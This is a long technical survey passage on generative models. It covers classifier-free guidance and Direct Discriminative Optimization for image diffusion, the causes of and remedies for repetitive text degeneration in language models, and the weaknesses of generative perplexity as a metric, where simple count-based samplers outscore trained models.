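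Guidance does not sample exactly from that distribution. Suppose that halfway through sampling, the images still contain noise with variance 1. The intended distribution plus this noise has a variance of 1.6, but the sampler applies the formula to the noisy densities, N(0, 2) and N(0, 4), which gives a variance of 1.33. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove a similar result for averaged models and conclude that guidance is a heuristic that comes close to its stated target. Either way, the likelihood reported for a model does not describe the images it produces under guidance.

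### Direct Discriminative Optimization

Guidance requires extra computation for every image. Zheng and colleagues' Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) instead changes the model itself. Like a GAN, it trains the model against a classifier that distinguishes real images from generated ones, but it doesn't need a second network for the classifier.

The procedure starts with two copies of a trained model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed and generates images. The other, q, is trainable. Because both models provide likelihoods, their ratio can serve as the classifier:

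D(x) = q(x) / [q(x) + reference(x)]

If q gives an image twice the likelihood that the reference does, D is 2/3, meaning the classifier considers the image real with a probability of two thirds. Training minimizes the usual classification loss:

−[average of log D(x) over real images] − [average of log (1 − D(x)) over reference images]

The first term raises the likelihood of real images, as maximum likelihood does. The second term lowers the likelihood of images that the old model generated. The best possible classifier would use the true data density p where this one uses q, so a flexible enough model would reach the minimum at q = p.

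In practice the loss needs two changes. Log-likelihoods of images run into the thousands, so D would almost always be close to 0 or 1 and provide hardly any gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a small number β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and give the second term a weight of its own. For diffusion models, they also replace the likelihoods with estimates from the variational bound. With β below 1 and a suitable weight, the minimum is no longer the data distribution. It is proportional to

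p(x) × [p(x) / reference(x)]^(1/β − 1)

This has the same form as guidance. For β = 0.1 the exponent is 9, so if the reference produces some kind of picture 10% too often, the new optimum divides the relative frequency of such pictures by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. Training stops long before it reaches that optimum. Each round takes less than 1% of the original training, and the best model from one round becomes the reference for the next.

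On CIFAR-10 with class labels, DDO lowered EDM's FID from 1.79 to 1.30 (the starting model scored 1.85 when Zheng and colleagues retested it). Continuing to train EDM with its original loss brought no improvement. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, DDO lowered the FID of EDM2, a newer version, from 1.96 to 1.26. All of these scores are without guidance. DDO also improved VAR, an autoregressive model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Its FID without guidance fell from 4.74 to 1.79, slightly better than the original model's published 1.90 with guidance.

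The best results took dozens of rounds and a search over β and the other weight, but most of the gain came early. The CIFAR-10 score with labels was 1.58 after one round.

### Is forward KL to blame?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains to escaping the mode covering of forward KL. Their starting models do not test this cleanly, because EDM's loss had already moved away from maximum likelihood, as its score of 3.21 bits per dimension shows. With exact likelihoods, the first DDO step also points in the same direction as maximum likelihood. At that step q and the reference are identical, and the average gradient of a model's log-likelihood over its own samples is zero, so the second term of the loss contributes nothing on average. The two methods differ only in later steps, when the overshoot from a small β also has an effect.

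A cleaner experiment is to train the same network with different losses. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) used a flow as the generator of a GAN so that they could compute its likelihood whichever loss they trained it with. They compared maximum likelihood, adversarial training, and a hybrid that adds the two losses. The adversarial loss was that of a Wasserstein GAN, which approximates how far probability must be moved to turn the generator's distribution into the data distribution. They measured sample quality by the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary between images.

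| Training on CIFAR-10 | NLL (bits per dimension) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Hybrid | 4.21 | 3.90 |

All three rows use the same flow architecture, so the objective matters even when capacity is fixed. The adversarial model scores more than 8 bits per dimension, which means it predicts real photographs worse than uniform guessing would. Its likelihood got worse during training while its samples improved. The likelihood was equally poor on training and validation images, so memorization was not the reason.

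On the simpler handwritten digits of MNIST, the hybrid had both the best sample score and a likelihood about 8 nats per image better than maximum likelihood alone, so there was no trade-off between the two.

*Flow-GAN* does not show that forward KL in particular is at fault, because adversarial training changes more than the divergence. The second network scores images using convolutional features, which are probably more sensitive to visible structure than to exact pixel values. Adversarial training also extends to all f-divergences, including forward KL.

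Another experiment did vary the divergence, with a result that contradicts the simple account. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Di[M]O*, trained a generator to reproduce in one step what a masked diffusion model of ImageNet produces in 16. For each image token, the student minimized a mixture of the two divergences from the teacher:

(1 − β) × forward KL + β × reverse KL

FID generally improved as β, the weight on reverse KL, fell. The best β was −0.2, which rewards the student for a higher reverse KL. This suggests that mode covering was not the main cause of bad images, because if it were, more reverse KL should have helped. The final one-step model had an FID of 6.91, compared with 6.60 for its teacher.

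Zhu and colleagues' student had an easier task than a model trained on photographs. Guidance had already sharpened the teacher's distribution, and the student can represent any distribution over a single token. FID also penalizes missing variety, which favors forward KL. Still, the result shows that forward KL can train a good generator when the model can fit the target closely.

The competing explanation is limited capacity, and the published scores of the EDM2 family provide a rough test of it. The table shows FIDs on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, as collected by Zheng and colleagues.

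| Parameters | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.53 | 2.91 | – |
| 280 million | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| 777 million | 2.06 | 1.88 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

Classifier-free guidance helps larger models less. It lowers the smallest model's FID by 0.62 and the largest's by only 0.10, as one would expect if limited capacity caused the excess spread. But autoguidance still lowers the largest model's FID by 0.66, so the excess spread persists at this size. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, going from 777 million to 1.1 billion parameters left the FID at 1.33, while DDO lowered the FID of a model with 280 million parameters to 0.97.

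Gladstone and colleagues argue that size might not be enough because the training objective limits how many modes a single prediction can capture. They interpret guidance as a correction for the resulting blur. To fix this, they generate several candidates for each training image and update the network only on the closest one. This method gave an FID of 1.43 on ImageNet without guidance, and its gains grew with model size and the amount of data.

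This argument is strongest for models that generate in one or a few large steps. A diffusion model with very small steps should predict an average, because the sampler requires that average to reproduce the data distribution. The "limited capacity" in the Gaussian example also comes from the model's shape, since a single Gaussian has only one peak no matter how many parameters it has.

Forward KL seems to determine what kind of error a limited model makes, while the model's size and form determine how large the error is. The case against forward KL by itself is therefore weak.

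### What a lower FID can cost

The most direct drawback of sharpening is reduced diversity. Researchers measure diversity by recall, the share of real images that have generated images close to them in a network's feature space. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to real ones. In the figures Xu and colleagues collect for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, guidance raises DiT's precision from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowers its recall from 0.67 to 0.57. It lowers the recall of ADM, an earlier diffusion model, by the same amount. Guidance doesn't always reduce recall, however. It improves the FID of the more recent LightningDiT from 2.17 to 1.35 while recall stays at 0.65.

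A single FID score can hide a loss of variety, because a reduction in bad images can outweigh it. Zheng and colleagues judge DDO by FID and Inception Score, neither of which measures recall separately. They also use FID to choose the best model in each round, which gives the method many chances to benefit from the metric's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs. A generator that scores 1.26 is already below that, and at this level a lower FID need not mean better pictures, even allowing for differences in resolution and reference images.

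Guidance is the easiest remedy to try first, because it needs no further training if the network can already denoise without a label, and its strength can be adjusted for each image. DDO makes more sense for a model that will generate enough images to justify the fine-tuning. There is much less reason to use either for compression or for completing real photographs. A developer who uses either method can check for lost variety by measuring recall before and after, and should choose the settings with one metric and report the result with another.

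## Producing open-ended text: degeneration and how to avoid it

Language models trained to maximize likelihood predict human writing well, but the text they give the highest probability is often dull, repetitive or even empty. Researchers call this text degeneration and disagree about whether the decoder, the training objective, the data or the network causes it.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not been trained on, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method.

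One prompt was the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, began with a plausible sentence about a journal article and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Widening the search to 64 or more candidates made the output end immediately after the prompt.

Under GPT-2, the human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38 (3.63 bits per token) and the beam-search continuations 1.48 (0.57 bits per token). At these rates, 100 tokens of beam-search text are about 2^306 times as probable as 100 tokens of human text. Beam search therefore produced loops because the model gives them its highest probabilities, not because the search missed better text that was more probable. In human text, the probability rises and falls from token to token and seldom stays high for long.

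### From greedy search to nucleus sampling

A decoder is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. Suppose the text so far is "The vet examined the", and the model assigns "dog" a probability of 40%, "cat" 20%, "horse" 15%, "rabbit" 10% and "llama" 5%. The remaining 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens that make no sense here.

Greedy search picks the most probable token, "dog", then does the same for the next position. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. With two beams, it keeps "dog" and "cat", tries every possible token after each, and keeps the two most probable pairs. If "dog" has a probability of 40% and the best token after it has 30%, that pair has a probability of 12%. If "cat" has a probability of 20% and the best token after it has 70%, that pair has a probability of 14%. Greedy search misses this more probable pair because it discards "cat" at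 the first step.

Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. At 10% per token, the chance of drawing at least one senseless token in 20 draws is 88%. The other sampling methods reduce this risk by changing the distribution before the draw:

| Next token | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40% | 68.1% | 66.7% | 47.1% |
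| cat | 20% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| horse | 15% | 9.6% | 0 | 17.6% |
| rabbit | 10% | 4.3% | 0 | 11.8% |
| llama | 5% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 senseless tokens | 10% | 0.004% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. At t = 0.5, it squares them, which nearly eliminates the senseless tokens but also makes "dog" much more common. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 40 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 85%, and divides each probability by that total.

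Some positions in a text allow hundreds of good next tokens, and others only one. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every position, so k = 2 discards nearly all the good tokens where there are hundreds, and k = 40 admits 39 bad ones where there is only one good token. Nucleus sampling varies the number of tokens it keeps according to the distribution at each position.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods by perplexity under GPT-2, by how often a passage ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, and by HUSE. HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to test how well a classifier can distinguish generated text from human text. A higher score is better because it means the classifier makes more errors.

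| Method | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
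| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling performs best, but only narrowly ahead of top-k with a large k. The HUSE scores are also for slightly altered samplers. Top-k and nucleus sampling give most tokens zero probability, which would have pushed their scores close to zero, so the researchers mixed 10% of the original distribution back in.

Pure sampling shows that the decoder is not GPT-2's only problem. Under GPT-2, the model's own samples have an average negative log-likelihood 0.88 bits per token higher than human text. If the model were perfect, the two averages would be equal. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so the errors build up.

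### When the most probable translation is empty

Translation leaves much less freedom than storytelling, and beam search has long been the usual decoder for it. Because beam search examines few candidates, it can miss the most probable translation, and for years nobody knew how often it did. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured this with an exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can abandon every partial translation that is already less probable.

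They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a Transformer trained to translate into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 with ten beams and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search with ten beams missed the most probable translation in 57.7% of cases, and these misses kept the score up. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, also reports that BLEU peaks at ten beams and falls with more beams because the translations get too short.

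Much of this follows from multiplying token probabilities. If each token in a 30-token translation has a probability of about 70%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping at once, the empty translation is the most probable one, even though a sampler would hardly ever produce it. The problem should be worse for longer sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

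Ruling out very short translations did not remove the bias, because the most likely remaining translation was often still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common correction, gave translations of about the right length. On the sentences for which the constrained searches finished in time, exact search with this correction scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. The model apparently ranks translations of the right length quite well, though real systems don't have access to that length.

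### The case against the decoder

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that such results discredit the search for the most probable output, not the model or maximum likelihood. This search is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, and its target is called the mode. They found that translation models reproduce various statistics of their data well, while the output of beam search departs from those statistics. The most probable translations hold so little of the total probability that they call the mode "essentially arbitrary".

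Eikema and Aziz recommend decoders that use the whole distribution, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding. The sampled form of this method draws many translations from the model, measures how similar each is to the others, and outputs the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation has little in common with the rest, so it is not chosen. They report competitive results with an approximation to this method.

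*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a fair criticism of a model has to consider its whole distribution, but asks why the mode is bad, a question that remains even if the mode is rare. The most probable text can lie outside the typical set of a perfect model, which explains dull text but not empty translations. Human translators practically never leave a sentence blank, so a perfect model would give blanks practically no probability. The empty mode is therefore a model error, though a small one in probability, and noise in the training data may contribute to it.

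In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues (2022) attribute dull text to low information content. A token's information content is its negative log-likelihood, so highly probable text carries little information. Their decoder keeps only tokens whose information content is close to the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is the average information content at that position.

In the example of the vet, the entropy is 3.28 bits. "Dog" carries 1.32 bits, "cat" 2.32, "horse" 2.74, "rabbit" 3.32, "llama" 4.32 and each senseless token 13.29. A decoder that allows a distance of 1.5 bits from the entropy keeps everything from "cat" to "llama". It excludes the senseless tokens, but also "dog", the most probable token, which nucleus and top-k sampling always keep. *Generative AI-Based Text Generation Methods Using Pre-Trained GPT-2 Model* (2024) lists sensitivity to the threshold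 among the method's drawbacks. In this example, raising the threshold to 2 bits would let "dog" back in.

The argument that the decoding method causes degenerate text is strongest for translation, where samples from the model match the data. It is weaker for GPT-2, because sampling from the model's unaltered distribution produced incoherent text.

### The case against the objective

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute degeneration to the maximum likelihood objective itself. It adjusts the whole next-token distribution with little emphasis on which token ranks first, although greedy search uses only that token. It also trains the model to continue human text, whereas during generation the model has to continue its own.

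A 16-layer Transformer trained with the standard loss produced greedy continuations in which 43% of the phrases were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also predicted recent words too often when the context was human text. Its top prediction appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Its top predictions on held-out text included only 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the text itself.

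The last two comparisons are weaker criticisms than they seem, because they compare the model's most probable token with the token that occurred. Even a perfect language model's top predictions would contain fewer rare words than real text, just as the best guess for a coin biased towards heads is always heads, even though it sometimes lands tails.

Welleck and colleagues' remedy is unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for tokens that should not come next:

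loss = −log P(correct token) − α × Σ log [1 − P(c)]

The sum runs over the "negative candidates" c, which are the tokens already in the context, except the correct next token. The penalty is 0.01 nats for a candidate with a probability of 1%, 0.69 nats at 50% and 2.30 nats at 90%, and the constant α sets its weight. A second version has the model generate a continuation, then penalizes the tokens in any repeated phrases. Fine-tuning with this version took fewer than 1,500 updates. Welleck and colleagues report less repetition at a similar perplexity, and human judges preferred the resulting models' beam search output to text sampled from the standard model with nucleus sampling.

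Log loss is attractive partly because it is a proper scoring rule, and the new loss is not one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with a true probability of 50%, and one has appeared before. With α = 1, the expected loss is −0.5 log q − log (1 − q), where q is the model's probability for the earlier token. This is lowest at q = 1/3, so a model that matched the data exactly would get a worse loss than one that underestimated legitimate repetition.

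The success of the penalty does not prove that likelihood caused the repetition, because a loss that penalizes repetition should reduce it whatever its cause.

### The case against the training data

Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that models repeat themselves because their training texts do. According to Vera Zúñiga's summary in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), they sorted five datasets by how repetitive the texts were and trained GPT-2 on the different portions. More repetitive training text was associated with more repetitive output. To test for a causal effect, they randomly blocked the model's attention to repetitive words during training. They concluded that a single factor, whether training penalizes repetition in the data, underlies several rival explanations, including the one that attributes repetition to the training objective.

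This is the best causal evidence for any of the diagnoses, but it comes from one model design. Vera Zúñiga looked for the same link in 17 existing models. He gave each model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, moved the two-token window forward by one and continued. For each of 96 random starts, he recorded whether the model ended up repeating a single token forever.

Eight of the 17 models did so often enough for him to call them "funnels". Several of the models had learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, which allows a comparison with the corpus held fixed:

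| Model | Parameters | Starts that end in endless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |

The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo also held at larger sizes. The corpus therefore does not determine the behaviour by itself. Architecture does not explain the contrast either, because both families are Transformers from the same laboratory. The remaining possible explanations are the other differences between the two families, such as the tokenizer, the optimizer and the order of the data.

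Vera Zúñiga stresses that his observations cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. His measure is also far removed from how models are normally used. When he widened the window to 16 tokens, this kind of endless repetition disappeared in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt can change how a model is classified.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found two other influences on degeneration. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from old books, and controlled how often particular passages appeared. They then gave the models 500 tokens from a passage to continue by greedy search. When the excerpt came from the very start of a training sequence, the models could often reproduce what followed, but when it came from further in, recall dropped sharply and the continuation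 became repetitive and incoherent. Continuations were also worse for passages that had appeared less often in training, though less so with larger models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models degenerate when they fail to retrieve what they have memorized. Their result complements Li's more than it contradicts it, because Li and colleagues varied repetition within texts, while Xu and colleagues varied how often an entire passage appeared in training. In an extreme test with only 10,000 training sequences, recall also vanished when the excerpt came from further into the passage, but the text stayed coherent, so failed recall is not enough to cause degeneration.

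### The case against the network's feedback

Repetition tends to sustain itself, whatever starts it. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, GPT-2 gave the phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. In a 2022 paper, Jin Xu and others explained loops mainly by this self-reinforcement and proposed a remedy, DITTO, which trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalizes it for continuing the repetition.

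Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. For a text that enters a loop once, roughly

probability of a long loop ≤ probability of entering × ρⁿ

where ρ is the highest probability of staying in the loop for another step and n is the number of steps it takes to count as degenerate. If n is 100, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the second factor from 37% to 0.6%. A small change in the probability of escape can therefore matter far more than halving the number of entries.

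Lee and colleagues also tested how much repetition depends on how a loop starts. In 1,000 texts from a Llama model, they located the start of each loop, replaced its first two tokens with other highly probable ones, and generated the rest again. The share of texts that were mostly repetition fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy search and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. Part of the drop with sampling may come from drawing again, but greedy search has no randomness, so its drop came from replacing the two tokens.

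Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, give evidence that overconfident next-token probabilities don't fully explain loops. They continuously adjusted the temperature to keep the entropy of the next-token distribution constant. When they held it below a critical value, the models still fell into loops, even though the entropy could not shrink towards zero, which the usual account says must happen first.

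They think the sequence of the model's internal states gets confined to a small region, so they weakened the most persistent patterns in the model's stored representation of earlier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%, without any change to the training loss or data.

These findings describe how a loop keeps going, and the network could have learned this behavior from either the data or the objective. The diagnoses rule each other out less than their authors sometimes suggest. The data and the loss shape the feedback, and the decoder determines how often a text gets close enough to a loop for the feedback to take over.

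### Training objectives other than forward KL

Besides penalizing repetition directly, one can replace the forward KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes, or combine it with another objective. One alternative is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, which never exceeds 1. If 1% of the training texts are corrupted, giving them zero probability makes the forward KL infinite but adds at most 0.01 to the total variation distance.

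Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation (2020) ignores the training examples with the highest loss. Rare but good text also has a high loss, so the method can discard variety along with noise.

MixCE, a 2023 proposal by Zhang and others, mixes forward cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which penalizes unlikely output as reverse KL does. Since the reverse part depends on the unknown human distribution, MixCE approximates it by giving each training token a weight that grows with the model's own probability for it:

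weight = η + (1 − η) × P(token)

At η = 1 this is ordinary maximum likelihood. At η = 0, each update raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which corresponds to the improper linear score. Values in between moderately exaggerate the probability of likely outcomes. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and η = 0.5, the optimal model gives heads a probability of 77%. This exaggeration helps suppress an unreliable tail, but it also makes the model systematically underestimate the probability of rare text.

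Lee and colleagues compared several newer losses under the same conditions. They removed a quarter of the width of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes repetition worse, and fine-tuned the smaller model to imitate the original. The standard loss is the forward KL from the original model. ToDi mixes forward and reverse KL token by token. FOCUS reweights the forward KL to keep the smaller model from giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the original. RePAIR uses pairs of continuations that start where a loop begins, one with the loop and one without, and trains the model to give the one without the loop a higher average log-likelihood by some margin. MAUVE measures how similar generated and human text are overall, and higher is better.

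| Fine-tuning loss | Perplexity | Mostly repetition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 21.69 | 7.3% | 0.61 |
| Forward KL + unlikelihood | 21.67 | 5.37% | 0.61 |
| Forward KL + DITTO | 22.07 | 5.27% | 0.63 |
| Forward KL + RePAIR | 22.05 | 2.23% | 0.68 |
| ToDi (mixed KL) | – | 6.73% | 0.73 |
| FOCUS | 22.32 | 1.73% | 0.64 |
| FOCUS + RePAIR | 23.12 | 0.57% | 0.73 |

Mixing in reverse KL made the text more like human writing overall but hardly reduced the loops. The losses that target loops or unlikely tokens reduced repetition much more, but raised perplexity by up to 7%. On a larger model, Llama-2-13B, FOCUS alone raised perplexity by 11%. Unlikelihood training was unreliable. It increased repetition on that model from 1.13% to 1.50%, and also increased it in a test with instructions.

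Reducing repetition did not always improve the text, either. When Lee and colleagues used another language model to compare continuations, forward KL and FOCUS each won 40.1% of the time, although FOCUS had cut repetition by three quarters. Adding RePAIR to FOCUS gave it a modest advantage, 41.4% to 36.0%.

Preference training is another way to use bad outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of outputs and raises the likelihood of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the model. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used DPO on models that transcribe scanned documents, with looping transcriptions as the worse outputs wherever possible. They tested the models on 496 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese.

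| Model | Original | After likelihood fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

The figures are the shares of pages on which the model looped until it reached the token limit. Likelihood training usually reduced looping but increased it in one model, while DPO reduced it in all four. The lowest rates represent very few pages, since 0.20% of 496 pages is one page. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DPO also lowered the transcription score from 0.819 to 0.793.

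*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) traced repetition in 23 models from four families to a small set of internal units. Supervised fine-tuning, which maximizes likelihood, changed the patterns in these units considerably. Reward-based training mostly preserved the patterns but changed how often and how strongly the model used them. If this generally holds, a model that stops looping after reward-based training may still be able to loop, and unusual inputs could trigger it.

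### How often current models degenerate

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts with 16 open models from four families, using short, neutral prompts such as "Let's break this down." They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. They sampled with a temperature of 1.0 and a nucleus of 0.9, so greedy search cannot explain the repetition.

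By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. Once a loop started, it nearly always continued to the 4,096-token limit. Loops often started late, on average after about 6,300 characters for Qwen and 6,900 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so a test that generates only a few hundred tokens would miss most of them.

The rate is weak evidence about ordinary conversations because Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the template, the models often answered such prompts with a short question about what the user wanted.

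Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that the leading chat models largely no longer need protection against repetition, even with greedy search. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, are more likely to repeat themselves. The developers of open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ recommended temperatures of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent loops, but sampling at these temperatures makes it difficult to get the same answer twice.

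The usual protection is a penalty applied during decoding. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared by a fixed amount, while a frequency penalty lowers it in proportion to how often the token has appeared. In a reasoning text of several thousand tokens, the frequency penalty eventually suppresses spaces, full stops and other tokens that the model needs, and the text becomes incoherent. The repetition penalty worked better in Ginart and colleagues' tests on science and mathematics questions, but at low temperatures up to about 4% of the answers still degenerated.

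Their own penalty is based on the compression method used in ZIP files. It lowers a token's score if the token would extend a match with a passage from the last 512 tokens, by an amount that depends on the match's length and how far back it is, so single common words are hardly affected. With this penalty, two open reasoning models ran at a temperature of zero with practically no loops and no loss of accuracy, and generation slowed by at most 0.55%. The penalty may interfere when the user wants repetition, such as the same letter written 100 times.

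## Scoring generated text and speech with another model's perplexity

Researchers compare diffusion language models mainly by generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of a model's samples under a second, fixed model, usually GPT-2 Large. But a low perplexity is poor evidence of good writing, since GPT-2 gave its own looping text a much lower perplexity than human text.

### Why diffusion models need a second model

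Diffusion language models, like diffusion models of images, provide only a variational bound on their likelihood. Some work on continuous vectors and convert these to tokens at the end, so computing an exact likelihood would also require integrating over all the vectors that become the same text.

As Pynadath, Shi and Zhang point out in *Generative Frontiers* (2026), the gap between bound and likelihood differs between model designs, so the model with the better bound may have the worse likelihood. The gap can also change while the model stays the same. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues narrowed the noise in the evaluation of one trained model by 1% in *Open CDLM* (2026), the bound on its perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4. A bound can still show that a diffusion model has a better likelihood than an autoregressive model, if the upper bound on the diffusion model's negative log-likelihood is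 below the autoregressive model's exact value on the same tokens. If the bound is above that value, either model could be better.

Even an exact likelihood would describe the model, not the sampler. Diffusion language models are fast because they fill in several tokens per step, but they draw those tokens independently, so a sampler can mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles" even if each prediction was reasonable. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) lowered the sampling temperature of three such models from 1 to 0.9. The held-out loss got worse in all 15 tests, while generative perplexity fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

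*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports generative perplexity, citing the mismatch between likelihood and sampler. Like most papers in the field, it also reports unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over texts. Unigram entropy is meant to expose repetition, since it is zero for a text that repeats one word.

### Why a collapsed generator gets the best score

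Write G for the distribution of the generated texts, R for the scorer's distribution and L for the number of tokens in a text. Generative perplexity is the exponential of a cross-entropy per token, and the cross-entropy splits in the usual way:

L × log(generative perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G || R)

Generative perplexity depends on H(G), the entropy of the generator under test, whereas the entropy term in held-out perplexity comes from the data and is the same for every model. Generative perplexity therefore improves when the generator gets closer to the scorer or produces less varied output.

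A generator gets the best possible score by producing the scorer's most probable text every time, with no variety, because an average of −log R(x) cannot be lower than the smallest value of −log R(x). If the scorer is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a generator that copies the coin exactly has a generative perplexity of 1.96, while one that always produces heads has 1.67. The KL term does little to prevent this loss of variety, because it is a reverse KL and hardly penalizes missing kinds of text.

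Smaller losses of variety also lower generative perplexity, by 26% if the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the KL per token stays the same. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by varying their temperatures between 0.875 and 1, with no obvious degeneration at any setting.

### Four samplers without training

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built four samplers from nothing but counts of tokens and phrases in the training text:

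- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
- Mirror draws half a text in this way and then repeats it.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when the list runs out, so it produces the same text every time.
- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from a list of the most common ones.

They compared these with trained models on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, using 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each source. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

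| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-k IID, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 outputs only a list that starts with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to", yet it beats the 1.3-billion-parameter model Plaid on both of the usual measures.

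The score is probably good because the list repeats about two and a half times within the 1,024 tokens, and GPT-2 predicts repeated passages easily. If the repeats added no loss, an overall average of 2.98 nats per token would mean that the first pass averaged 7.6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 2,000. GPT-2 may therefore assign the list itself a very low probability and still give the whole text a good score.

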